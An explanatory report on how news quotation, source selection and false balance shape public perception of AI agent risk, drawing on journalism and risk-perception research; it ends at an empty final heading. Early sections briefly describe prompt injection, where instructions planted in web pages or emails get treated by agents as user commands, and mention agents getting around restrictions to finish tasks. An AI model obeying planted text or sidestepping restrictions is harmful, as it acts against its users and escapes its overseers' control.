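# Press quotation and public perception of AI agent risk

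## What AI agents, quotations and risk perception are

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, for example by operating a browser, a computer or other software. Most of the agents now in wide use were released, or gained their main abilities, in 2024 and 2025. Few members of the public have examined one closely, and they learn about the dangers largely from news reports. Reporters can seldom test the systems themselves, so they rely on what executives, researchers and critics tell them. Much of what the public knows about agent risk therefore comes from quotations.

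### Agents and their kinds of harm

An AI agent takes actions such as opening pages, filling in forms, editing files and sending messages, whereas a chatbot answers and then waits. When OpenAI released Operator, its first agent, in January 2025, chief executive Sam Altman defined agents as systems that "can do work for you independently". In *Introducing Operator*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) repeated the definition and called the term "notoriously vague". Operator's users typed a request into a chat panel, such as booking a restaurant table, and the system worked through the booking site in a browser that OpenAI hosted. It often paused for confirmation, and users could take over to enter card details.

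*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 prominent agents, selected by a set of criteria rather than a settled definition of "agent". A system had to do most of a task without continuous input from the user. It had to break a broad goal into steps, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls (single uses of outside software, such as a search or a file edit) without step-by-step instructions. It also needed write access to a computer, so that it could change something outside the conversation, and had to handle vague requests across related tasks. Twelve of the 30 were chat applications with added tools, five worked mainly through a browser or a device, and thirteen automated business processes. The researchers warned that words like "pursue" and "choose" are shorthand for computation and do not imply human-like intention.

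Write access changes the danger an AI system poses. A chatbot usually does harm through a person who acts on its output, for instance by running malicious code it wrote, but an agent can do the damage directly, as Staufer and colleagues point out. *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio drawing the same contrast. With a chatbot, he said, "the human is in the loop", whereas an agent can work on a problem for "hours, days".

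Four kinds of harm come up often. The simplest is a mistake with a real account or file, such as a wrong payment or a deleted folder. Language models have always made errors. But an agent's autonomy makes it harder for people to step in before an error does harm, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary by the law blog Inside Privacy of the international report that Bengio chairs.

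Hostile text is a less familiar way for an agent to go wrong. In a prompt injection, somebody plants instructions in a web page or an email, and the agent treats them as if they came from its user. Willison wrote that an earlier demonstration agent from Anthropic had fallen to this attack "at the first hurdle". OpenAI gave its agent, Operator, a second model to monitor the screen and halt the work if anything looked suspicious. Within three days of the launch, a screenshot was circulating that showed Operator had stopped at the sentence "I can assist with any user request", which the user had typed as a meme caption.

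People also misuse agents on purpose. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites security analyses by AI companies which indicate that criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that an agent is often more likely to comply with a harmful request than the same language model running as a chatbot.

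An agent may also take steps that nobody requested, such as getting around a restriction to finish its task. The extreme form is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop a system. "Risk" in a headline may refer to any of these problems, from a lost file to loss of control.

The categories of risk overlap, and choosing one assigns some of the blame. OpenAI's launch material, for example, listed adversarial attacks on websites as a category of "model mistakes", although a prompt injection needs an attacker. A security researcher might well have classed the same event as a crime. Reporters have little independent documentation to check such wording against. Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on 30 agents in eight safety-related fields each, and found none for 135 of the 240 fields. Only four of the agents had safety evaluations of the agent itself, as distinct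 from the underlying model.

### Three ways to report a statement

Suppose an engineer tells a reporter, "The agent could delete files you never mentioned, but only if you've given it full access." The reporter can print this in at least three ways.

- Direct quotation: "The agent could delete files you never mentioned, but only if you've given it full access," the engineer said.
- Partial quotation: The engineer warned that the agent "could delete files you never mentioned".
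- Paraphrase: The engineer said that agents with full access to a computer might remove the wrong files.

A direct quotation presents the words in quotation marks as what the speaker said. A partial quotation places a few of the speaker's words, in quotation marks, in the journalist's own sentence. A paraphrase reports the statement in the journalist's words, without quotation marks. *Getting to the source* (Isom, 2025), a chapter of a journalism textbook, also distinguishes paraphrase from indirect quotation, which stays closer to the original wording. This report uses "paraphrase" for both.

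In the example, the paraphrase is more faithful than the partial quotation because it keeps the condition about full access. The partial quotation repeats the source's exact words but omits the condition, and the verb "warned" is the reporter's. Quotation marks show only that the words between them are the source's. Isom notes that reporters tend to use partial quotations for words that are especially clear, sensitive or controversial, and that the Associated Press, whose stylebook many American newsrooms follow, thinks reporters overuse them.

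In 1991, the linguist Allan Bell gave three reasons why journalists quote people, even though paraphrase is shorter and often clearer. *Reportable Facts and a Personal Touch* (Landert, 2015) sets them out with examples from *The Times* of London. The first is authority, because a powerful person's statement is news in itself, and the journalist need only verify that the person made it, since the speaker is responsible for its content. The second is distance. For example, a 1985 report attributed the phrase "nation of liars" to an American defence official, so the paper could print the insult without endorsing it. The third is colour, because quotations can include slang and metaphor that news style otherwise forbids.

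Landert adds that quotations can convey emotion, which was rare in those the *Times* printed in 1985 but prominent in those on its website in 2010. After gunmen attacked Togo's football team that year, the site quoted an assistant coach from Mozambique: "We have goose bumps". The quotation lets the reader feel what it was like to be near the attack, though it adds no new fact about it.

One quotation can serve several of these purposes at once. If a well-known scientist says that agents will escape human control, quoting the line adds authority and drama without committing the newspaper to the claim. The reporter has checked only that the scientist said it, but a reader may take the quotation marks as a sign that somebody has checked the claim as well. According to *Media and Quoting* (Haapanen and Perrin, 2017), a quotation looks to the audience like the speaker's own utterance with minimal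 interference, while journalists use it to control the discussion and still appear impartial.

Quotations have also become shorter. According to studies that Haapanen and Perrin collect, the average clip of a presidential candidate speaking in American television election coverage shrank from 43 seconds in 1968 to 7.7 seconds in 2004. These figures cover only political broadcasting, but a short quotation in any medium has less room for qualifications.

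### Hedges and tone

A hedge is a word or clause that limits a claim by probability, condition, scope or degree of confidence. The documents that OpenAI published with Operator, which Willison excerpted, contain most of these types. The statement that Operator "may encounter novel use cases" is hedged by probability, and the remark that the underlying model performs best on "short, repeatable tasks" limits scope. "We expect" marks a claim as a forecast. The invented engineer's clause "only if you've given it full access" is a condition.

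Some hedges are easy to mistake for padding. OpenAI stated that its model had recognised all but one of the prompt injections in "an early internal red-teaming session", in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. That phrase limits the claim to one session, which the company ran before the public had used the product. Without it, the sentence would become a claim about how well the model detects attacks in general.

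Tone is the attitude a speaker conveys by voice, timing or manner, such as irony, doubt or alarm. An engineer who says "Oh, it's perfectly safe" with a short laugh means nearly the opposite of the printed words. Haapanen and Perrin observe that intonation, stress and pauses have no conventional counterpart in writing. Writers who want readers to catch their attitude have to spell it out, as Willison did when he wrote "Color me skeptical" after reading OpenAI's account of its defences.

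If a speaker hedges only by tone of voice, with a drawn-out "well" or a rising "possibly", the transcript records a firmer claim than the people in the room heard.

### How people judge risk

Risk perception is a person's judgment of how likely and how bad a harm is, including how much it frightens them. The standard way to study it, called the psychometric paradigm, comes from the American psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues. From the late 1970s, they asked people to rate many hazards on the same scales and looked for patterns in the ratings. Slovic's survey of the field, *Perception of risk* (1987), argued that this research is useful because well-intended policies may fail if policymakers do not understand how people think about hazards.

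The method is clearest in *Rating the Risks*, which Slovic wrote with Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein. Members of the League of Women Voters, students, members of the Active Club and experts on risk each ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk, including handguns, nuclear power, swimming and home appliances. They gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so 200 meant twenty times as risky. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest. The Active Club ranked it eighth, and the experts also thought it much less risky than the League and the students did. But the experts were more worried than the lay groups about X-rays, surgery and swimming.

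The researchers found technical estimates of deaths per year for 25 of the items. The experts' scores correlated so closely with these estimates that the researchers concluded experts took "risk" to mean annual fatalities. Laypeople's scores correlated only moderately with the estimates.

To find out what else lay people had in mind, the researchers had all four groups rate each hazard on nine qualities. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* lists them: whether people take the risk voluntarily, how soon the effects come, how well those exposed understand it, how well science understands it, how far people can control it, how new it is, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people dread it, and how severe the consequences are. Many of these ratings rose and fell together. Factor analysis, a statistical technique that replaces correlated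 measures with a few underlying ones, reduced the nine to two. Dread risk covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly. Unknown risk covers those that seem new, hard to observe, slow to show their effects and poorly understood. Later studies have repeatedly found a further factor, the number of people exposed.

The experts described the hazards on the nine qualities much as everyone else did, but their risk scores had no relation to any of the nine. They recognized that nuclear power was dreaded and unfamiliar, for example, but did not count those qualities as risk. League members' and students' risk scores could be predicted almost perfectly from their ratings of dread and lethality and their estimates of the death toll in a normal year and a disastrous one.

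So the disagreement was partly about what "risk" means and partly about facts. Almost 40 percent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were disastrous, whereas an official reactor study estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths. But the experts' advantage on the facts was smaller than these figures suggest. *Rating the Risks* describes the technical estimates for power plants as uncertain inferences about processes that nobody fully understood.

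In theory, AI agents should rate high on both unknown risk and dread. They are new, they often work in the background, and specialists disagree about what they may do, all of which should raise unknown risk. Dread should rise too, because long stretches without supervision suggest weak control and talk of loss of control suggests catastrophe. Other features should lower perceived risk: the user chooses to switch the agent on and can often stop it, and an error such as a botched restaurant booking is not fatal. That reassurance doesn't extend to people who never chose to use an agent but whose website or data it damages. A reader's answer probably depends on which of the four harms the news has brought to mind.

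That is reasoning by analogy, and nobody seems to have published dread and unknown-risk ratings for AI agents. The nearest measurement is of generative AI. In April 2025, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, had 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology, rate seven digital hazards on seven-point scales. Generative AI, which the questionnaire defined as software that produces text, images or video, was the only hazard that fell in the region of high dread and high unknown risk. Yet the same workers scored generative AI and ordinary web browsing lowest for overall riskiness, far below malware and identity theft. Perceived riskiness correlated with dread for every hazard, but only weakly with unfamiliarity.

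That is some evidence against the assumption that a strange technology must alarm people. The workers may have seen little harm in a program that writes text, but other surveys do not settle whether they would say the same of one that can spend their money. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) surveyed 200 American adults, but it illustrated "AI agents" with chatbots and robots and asked about social intelligence. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) found the old contrast between experts and the public in AI too, with academic AI experts seeing less risk and more benefit than lay people. However, it concerns AI in general, and AI has no equivalent of the annual death table against which Slovic's group could check the judgments of both experts and the public.

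### The path of a quotation

A quotation about an AI agent starts to take shape before the interview, when an editor and a reporter choose a subject and an angle, which narrows the range of people worth calling. The reporter then picks a speaker, and broadcasters often hold a preliminary interview to find out who can answer concisely. During the interview, the reporter's questions steer what the speaker says. The reporter then moves part of the conversation into an article, which Haapanen and Perrin call recontextualisation. In print, this also means turning speech into writing, usually with some editing. Someone decides whether to quote the words in full, quote part of them or paraphrase them, which verb introduces them, what appears next to them, and whether a fragment goes in the headline. Readers, who did not hear the interview, judge from the result how likely and how severe the harm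 is. As readers discuss the quotation, other outlets repeat it and officials respond to it, the public's reaction may grow or fade. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues set out to explain this process in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988).

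## Who is quoted about AI risk, and how opposing experts are paired

### How a reporter finds a speaker

A reporter writing about a new AI agent on a same-day deadline will usually start with the company that made it, which provides a blog post, an executive's statement and a press officer to answer questions. An academic who might dispute the company's claims first has to hear about the product, perhaps try it, and find time to talk before the deadline. Reporters also find sources in earlier coverage, which favours people who have already proved easy to reach and quote. A newsroom can end up quoting mostly companies this way, even if it has no sympathy for them.

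*Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, by Lüders, Promies and colleagues, summarises the work of Daniel Nölleke, a German communication scholar, on how journalists choose experts. In his account, journalists value experts mainly for practical qualities, such as reliability, and superficial ones, such as prominence, attractiveness and concise speech. He mentions knowledge of the subject only briefly. Lüders and colleagues suspect that knowledge matters more when the subject is a new technology, because reporters often don't understand it themselves.

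Fame seems to matter less than one might expect in determining who speaks about language models in the press. In ten German newspapers and magazines between November 2022 and April 2024, Elon Musk accounted for 33 of the 1,247 appearances by speakers on the subject and Sam Altman for 32, but about five in six speakers appeared only once.

### Counts of sources in AI news

Later researchers usually start from the count of sources in *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), which analysed eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream British outlets. Industry supplied 33 percent of the distinct sources, almost twice as many as academia, and a company's product, initiative or announcement prompted nearly 60 percent of the articles, as Nielsen recalled in Nieman Lab's *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine* (2024). Industry sources outnumbered government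 sources six to one, and most were chief executives or other senior managers, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*.

That press release gives the 33 percent as a share of articles, whereas Nielsen gives it as a share of sources. The two shares can differ because one article may quote an executive, a professor and a minister. Nielsen's version fits better with a follow-up, the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, which puts academics at around 17 percent of sources.

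The highest recent figure comes from the *New York Times*, where 67 percent of the people quoted in a sample of AI articles from January to March 2024 worked in the commercial technology industry (Barakat, 2024, *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*). The other 33 percent included people from government, universities and campaign groups. The newspaper described industry insiders as "AI experts" and a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert", which implies that experts normally work inside the companies. The evidence is narrow because the sample covers only three months of one American newspaper, and Barakat does not state how many articles it contained.

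In the German press, Lüders and colleagues found that business and science each accounted for about 30 percent of speaker appearances, and politicians and officials for 12 percent. Among speakers with expertise in AI or its consequences, 41 percent could build AI systems, 25 percent assessed ethical and social consequences, and only 20 percent studied how the systems work. Many of the scientists were therefore discussing consequences, and readers seldom heard from independent experts who could check a company's technical claims. Reporters writing about agents need such experts, for instance to judge whether a defence against prompt injection works. The expertise percentages are tentative because two coders working separately did not agree closely enough on speakers' expertise.

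The method of counting can change which group appears most prominent in coverage of AI. In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) used two methods to analyse the same American, British, German and Swiss newspaper coverage from November 2020 to November 2022. Human coders recorded who put forward each interpretation of AI. Journalists supplied 62.6 percent of them, business people 13.4 percent, scientists 11.5 percent and politicians 3.2 percent. Politicians ranked first, with 32.8 percent, when software counted the named people and organisations that appeared as the subject of a sentence, whether or not they were speaking.

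The human figures are the better guide to quotation. They also show the limits of counting sources, since journalists supplied most of the interpretation themselves.

The newest and largest count covers mentions of organisations rather than quotations. In *Supplementary Materials for ‘Echoes of influence’*, García-García, Chaqués-Bonafont and Fernández-i-Marín (2026) used a language model to tag every organisation named in 37,954 articles about AI from eight newspapers in Italy, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States, published between 2018 and 2024. Companies appeared in 88 percent of the articles, academic institutions in 50 percent, non-governmental organisations in about 32 percent and trade unions in 4 percent. An article about a lawsuit against OpenAI would count as naming a company even if it quoted nobody from OpenAI.

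Newspapers in the same country also differed. Non-governmental organisations appeared in 44 percent of the *Guardian*'s articles and 32 percent of those in the *Times*. Business was mentioned often, but the average tone towards it was slightly negative in the *Guardian*, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, and positive in the Italian and Spanish papers.

Excluding journalists, business is the largest group of speakers, or tied for the largest, in every manual count, with a share of about 30 to 67 percent. Interest groups make up a very small share of speakers. None of the counts goes beyond 2024 or separates agents from other kinds of AI, so applying them to stories about agents is an inference.

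Quoting many business people probably makes coverage more hopeful, but it doesn't determine the tone, because a company's chief executive can be quoted in an alarming story as well as a positive one. In the articles that Zai and colleagues coded by hand, business people and politicians were the most euphoric speakers, and civil society speakers were the most critical. Nielsen cites Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues, who reviewed 30 studies and found that most research describes AI coverage as largely positive. He also cites the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented articles that emphasize possible human extinction.

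### Which risks the news covers

Two studies from 2025 counted the dangers mentioned in AI news rather than the people quoted. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) draws on English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. The researchers found 178,172 articles but could collect only 31,252 because of paywalls and dead links, so the sample leans towards free news.

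The language model GPT-4o then picked out the articles that reported an effect of AI, summarised each negative effect and assigned it to one of seven categories from a catalogue of AI risks maintained at MIT. The researchers checked the categories against 300 summaries they had labelled by hand. The model reached an F1 score of 0.90, which combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of true cases it found, where 1 is perfect. In all, 12,385 articles reported at least one negative effect.

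Socioeconomic and environmental harm appeared in 44.6 percent of the South African articles, 37.3 percent of the American ones and 25.1 percent of the Israeli ones. Misuse by malicious actors ranged from 31.1 percent in the United States to 38.6 percent in Australia. System safety, failures and limitations, which would probably include an agent deleting the wrong folder, peaked at 21.4 percent in Israel. Overreliance and loss of human agency was the least common category, at 9.3 percent across the sample.

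The researchers added political ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check for the American outlets. The percentages below are shares of articles from outlets the site rates as left or right, excluding the three groups between them.

| Risk category | Left outlets | Right outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
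| Discrimination and toxicity | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-wing and left-wing outlets can have similar percentages for a type of risk but write about different fears. Under misuse, right-wing outlets wrote about governments making AI "woke", while left-wing outlets wrote about AI spreading extremist content. Under system failures, right-wing outlets described extinction and loss of control, while left-wing outlets described guardrails that break easily. The right-wing figures come from only about 460 articles, less than 6 percent of the American sample.

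The companion study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), extended the search to 27 countries and analysed 16,312 articles that reported negative effects. GPT-4o sorted these articles using a much longer list of categories and did worse, with an F1 score of 0.60. The researchers therefore reported only the six broad categories in which the model had found at least 70 percent of the cases. Societal risks, such as economic disruption and political deception, appeared in 50.6 percent of the articles, and legal and rights-related risks in 32.9 percent. Existential risks appeared in only 7.2 percent, although critics often say the press is obsessed with them. The figure was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0 percent, and lowest in Africa. Right-wing outlets covered existential risk more than left-wing ones (9.1 percent versus 6.8 percent).

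Both studies measure the topics of articles, not the quotations in them. An article counts towards existential risk if it reports that danger at all, whether a laboratory's chief executive raises it in the headline or the reporter mentions it near the end. The percentages show how often readers could have come across a topic, but not who raised it or how firmly. The articles stop in October 2024, before the launch of Operator.

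### One expert from each side

Suppose 100 experts have examined a new defence against prompt injection. Ninety think it fails and ten think it works. A reporter quotes one person from each side, accurately and at equal length. The article makes expert opinion look evenly split when it is 90 to 10. Each expert in the minority had a 1 in 10 chance of being quoted, compared with 1 in 90 for each expert in the majority.

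If the reporter had drawn two names from a hat, the chance of getting one from each side would have been:

2 × (90/100) × (10/99) ≈ 0.18

If experts divide 90 to 10 and a reporter picks two at random, both will come from the majority about 81 percent of the time. But a reporter who always quotes one expert from each side will present the same pairing whether experts divide 90 to 10, 60 to 40 or 50 to 50, so readers can't tell from the quotations how expert opinion divides. Critics call this false balance when an article gives opposing views similar space although expert opinion is not evenly divided.

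Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether readers can correct for false balance if they know the true split of opinion. He started with film reviews. In three experiments with about 800 Americans in total, participants estimated the overall review scores of ten unnamed films. For each film, they saw a table of how many critics had written positive, mixed and negative reviews. Critics largely agreed that five of the films were good and were divided or lukewarm about the other five. Some participants also read excerpts from the most positive and most negative reviews, and Koehler told them how he had chosen the excerpts.

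Participants who read the opposed excerpts distinguished less sharply between the good films and the mediocre ones, even though the table already contained the information they needed. The effect was modest in the first two experiments, at 0.29 and 0.35 standard deviations, but rose to 0.59 in the third, where participants had to rate each excerpt and so could not skip it. News readers may well pay more attention to a lively quotation than to a background sentence about the field, in which case the laboratory figures would understate the effect on them.

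The third experiment also measured how much participants thought the critics agreed. The average rating was 3.63 among those who saw only the table and 2.53 among those who also read the opposed excerpts. Another group, which read two excerpts from typical, middling reviews, averaged 4.48. Quotations can therefore exaggerate agreement as well as conflict, so a reporter who quotes two people from the majority and leaves out the dissenter also influences how much agreement readers perceive.

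Koehler then moved to economics, which is closer to the disputes that journalists cover. Each of 402 participants saw one statement and the percentages of a panel of economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Roughly 90 percent of the panel agreed with the statements on a carbon tax and on surge pricing, but the panel was divided on those about robots and the minimum wage. Adding one comment from each side again made people perceive less agreement. On the high-consensus issues, it also made them less likely to think experts agreed enough to guide government policy. Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance* reported that people who read the comments were about one-third less likely to believe there was a consensus.

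Koehler suggests several causes but doesn't test which is right. One is that people find it hard to discount an example even when they know it was chosen for being unusual. In an older experiment, viewers of an interview with a sadistic prison guard drew conclusions about guards in general from him, although they knew he was exceptionally cruel. Another possible cause is that two opposed comments may lead readers to picture two camps and move towards a view midway between them.

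Studies that used news articles without a table of expert opinion, several of which Koehler reviews, have had less consistent results. Graham Dixon, Christopher Clarke and colleagues found that balanced articles about the discredited link between vaccines and autism made readers perceive more disagreement and less certainty among experts. But Corbett and Durfee (2004) found no reliable effect from adding a dissenting expert's comments to an article. Jensen and Hurley (2012) found that reading pairs of conflicting articles raised perceived uncertainty on one issue and lowered it on another.

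The usual remedy is a weight-of-evidence statement, which tells readers where most experts stand. In the invented example, it might read, "Nine in ten specialists who have examined the defence think it fails." The BBC Trust and the American broadcaster NPR have both recommended this kind of reporting. Koehler, of the University of Waterloo, noted in *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think* that little research had examined whether such statements work.

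His tables were an ideal version of such a statement, but they did not remove all the distortion. Because every participant saw a table, the experiments cannot measure how much the tables helped. Megan Imundo and David Rapp addressed that question for climate change in *When Fairness Is Flawed* (2022). They found that presenting both sides as equals lowered people's estimates of the scientific consensus, and that a weight-of-evidence statement reduced the effect. Together, these results suggest that the statement reduces the distortion caused by pairing opposing quotations but does not eliminate it. None of these experiments was about AI risk, and the closest topic was the economists' statement about robots.

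### Whether false balance applies to AI

An accusation of false balance is justified only if most experts are known to agree on the answer to a specific question. For example, about 97 percent of climate scientists accept that humans are warming the planet. "Is AI dangerous?" is too vague to have a majority answer in that sense, but most experts do agree on some narrower questions about AI.

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction, a much more even split than 90 to 10. The researchers also disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, but they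 broadly agreed that work on reducing AI risks deserved higher priority.

Severin Field found a similar mixture in a smaller survey of 111 AI experts, reported in *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). The experts clustered around two views, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent, but 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

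The best argument for paired quotation is that researchers have not settled how likely a catastrophe is, so a journalist who quotes only one side makes the question look settled. Even a weight-of-evidence statement would have to report a wide spread of opinion. The argument fails for narrower questions. Pairing a researcher who wants more safety work with one who thinks it pointless would misrepresent the people Grace and colleagues surveyed. It would also misrepresent the evidence to quote someone who denies that hostile web pages can mislead agents as the equal of someone who has shown that they can.

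Pairing opposing experts can misrepresent their disagreement even when it is real. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, yet 48 percent of these optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. These respondents fit neither side of the usual pairing, in which one expert predicts disaster and the other dismisses the risk. Reporters could also quote someone with this mixed view and print the range of estimates beside the quotations. Both surveys predate the agent incidents of 2026, however, and researchers may have changed their minds since.

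Any such tally also depends on who counts as an expert. Koehler's economists belonged to a fixed panel, but a reporter covering AI has to choose among people who build the systems, people who study them and people who study their effects on society. Many of the best-informed people have money at stake. In *Trying to Make Sense of the AI Experts*, published by Talking Points Memo in September 2026, Josh Marshall argued that a controlled slowdown would benefit the leading laboratories financially by helping to preserve their lead, so their warnings might be self-interested. He still took the warnings seriously, because agents frequently do things that their own programmers cannot predict. Readers can weigh paired quotations in this way only if the reporter tells them who employs each speaker and what that employer stands to gain.

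## How an interview becomes a printed quotation

A reporter may talk with a source for an hour and quote four sentences. To find out how the reporter arrived at those sentences, a researcher needs a recording of the conversation as well as the article. Lauri Haapanen, a Finnish linguist who had worked as a journalist for ten years, knew of only two earlier studies that had checked newspaper or magazine quotations against the speakers' actual words. Both examined quotations from public events, such as press conferences and lectures, rather than private interviews.

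### Recordings and articles side by side

In *Monologisation as a Quoting Practice* (2016), Haapanen compared 20 recordings from 16 experienced journalists with the 21 articles they wrote from them. The recordings ran from under two minutes to an hour and 45 minutes, and the articles appeared in Finnish newspapers, magazines and websites between 2012 and 2014. He did not tell the journalists exactly what he was studying, so they had little reason to quote more carefully than usual.

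Haapanen divides quoting into three steps: the journalist selects a stretch of talk, places it in the article, and rewords it to fit there. His dissertation, *Quoting Practices in Written Journalism* (2017), follows an interview with a painter of sea scenes through all three. The journalist suggested that watercolours might be easier than oils for such subjects. The painter said no. When the journalist asked why, she said that she would tear through the paper, that watercolours didn't suit her, and that she had tried them long ago. The newspaper quoted her as saying, "I'm too temperamental. The paper would be torn with a single brushstroke."

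In that exchange, the painter did not call herself temperamental or mention a brushstroke. The journalist later explained that the painter's theatrical painting gestures as she talked had influenced the wording. The quotation was therefore based on something that happened during the interview, but in words the painter did not use.

*Problematising the restoration of trust through transparency* (Haapanen, 2022) describes an interview in which the president of Finland's Supreme Court gave a slow answer about the rule of law, full of pauses and repeated words. In print, the president said its basic structures were "well established" and "generally agreed to by all political movements". Haapanen thinks the core meaning survived, though he admits that such judgments are subjective. His verdict seems generous, because in the transcript the president said the structures were "widely accepted", without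 mentioning political movements, and added that Finland still had problems.

An exact transcript can make a fluent speaker look unsure, because readers notice a repeated "the the" or an unfinished sentence that listeners hardly notice. Journalists therefore need to do some editing just to give readers the impression that a listener would have had. The recordings show that they often edit much more than that, and that the amount varies between quotations in the same article and even within a single quotation.

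### Monologisation

Journalists also edit out their own part of the conversation, so that the interviewee seems to have spoken unprompted and without a break. Haapanen calls this monologisation.

The mildest case in his collection is a magazine profile of a dancer he calls Korhonen. The article prints two questions, "But what does the performance convey in practice?" and "Who is Korhonen on stage?", followed by her reply, "My approach has always gone towards not assuming a role." In the interview, the journalist first rambled about how universal the dancer's pieces seemed. She then asked whether Korhonen played roles on stage or performed as herself, and wondered aloud whether she was explaining it well. Korhonen said she understood and began to answer, searching for words, while the journalist murmured "mm" three times to keep her going.

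The printed version left all of that out. The reply stayed close to what Korhonen said, and the second printed question is a tidier version of the real one, but the journalist never asked the first. Haapanen suggests that the journalist added it for narrative reasons, to lead into the second. She also kept one colloquial Finnish pronoun in the reply, which makes the polished sentence sound like speech. Despite these changes, the article shows readers that Korhonen was answering somebody, and few of the other articles reproduced an exchange this fully.

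More often, the printed quotation omits the reporter's question. A librarian who gave feedback on amateur manuscripts told a reporter that she preferred short extracts. The reporter asked what "brief" meant in this case, and she described one text of more than a hundred pages. She had read thirty pages and browsed the rest. The newspaper quoted her as saying what she does "if there are about a hundred pages of text", which turned a single event into a general practice. A similar edit could turn a researcher's account of one test of an AI agent into a claim about what agents generally do.

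In another article, part of the quotation came from the journalist. An engineer was describing how her career had collapsed when she moved from China to Finland. The journalist asked whether it had been a hard situation to accept, and the engineer, who had been about to say something else, replied "yes yes it was". The business magazine quoted her as saying, "It was hard to accept." The line isn't false, since she had agreed with the sentiment, but she might never have raised the subject herself.

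An accurate quotation can still mislead readers when the question is left out. In 2015, a Finnish newspaper quoted a police officer on a gang rape in Helsinki: "The woman was not severely injured physically in this incident." Hundreds of readers commented, and many took the officer to be playing down the crime. The next day, a columnist in the same paper attacked the police for their dismissive attitude. Haapanen contacted the reporter, who said the sentence was a word-for-word answer to his question, "Was the victim severely injured?" The officer could hardly have said yes, since the police knew of no severe injuries at that stage, but a plain no would have ignored psychological harm. He chose a careful answer, which sounded callous without the question. The reporter's account of the exchange relies on his handwritten notes and memory.

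Interviews about AI risk seem especially open to this kind of misreading. Suppose a reporter asks an engineer, "Could an agent empty someone's bank account?" and the engineer says, "In principle, yes." The article might then quote the engineer as saying, "An agent could in principle empty someone's bank account." Readers would probably assume that the engineer raised the danger because it worried him. They might likewise take a reassuring answer to a reassuring question as the speaker's considered view. None of the examples above concerns AI, but the habit of leaving out the question doesn't depend on the subject.

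### The article's aim comes first

Comparing texts shows what journalists changed but not why. When Haapanen interviewed journalists about quoting for an earlier project, they mostly repeated the ideals in their textbooks. For his dissertation, he went through interview transcripts and the published articles with 11 journalists, asking why they had chosen each quotation, placed it where they did and worded it that way. Psychologists and education researchers call this method stimulated recall. With the evidence in front of them, the journalists found it harder to give textbook answers. When one of them saw how much she had edited, she admitted, "I was kind of stunned myself."

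Haapanen sorted the journalists' explanations into nine practices. When selecting material, they looked for lines that revealed the speaker's character or made the article more convincing. They also quoted claims they could not easily verify, which left the source responsible for those claims. They placed quotations where the story needed them and at regular intervals to break up their own text. When rewording, they turned speech into standard language, sometimes kept a colloquial word for flavour, clarified what they thought the speaker meant, and sharpened the line to suit its purpose in the story.

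Haapanen attributes all nine to one principle, that the aim of the article took priority over fidelity to the speaker's words. Journalists could leave the original wording alone if it already suited the article, but otherwise they changed it.

The aim can also determine whom a journalist quotes. Before Finland's 2018 presidential election, three journalists shared a 50-minute interview with one candidate and each wrote an article from it. One of them had noticed that the candidate had been inconsistent about Twitter bots. He wanted readers to know this but also "wanted to seem to remain neutral and objective", so he quoted critical statements by the candidate's opponents from his background material. A reporter who thinks a new AI agent is unsafe could do the same by finding a researcher who will say so.

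Haapanen does not blame individual reporters for this. Those he interviewed had received almost no training in quoting, in their education or at work. One said her newspaper was always too rushed to discuss it. Several relied on editing afterwards so that they could concentrate on gathering information during the interview. His sample is small and entirely Finnish, and people explaining past choices may make them sound more deliberate than they were. His finding about the reporters' aims is therefore less certain than the alterations, which anyone with the transcripts can check.

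### What the rules demand

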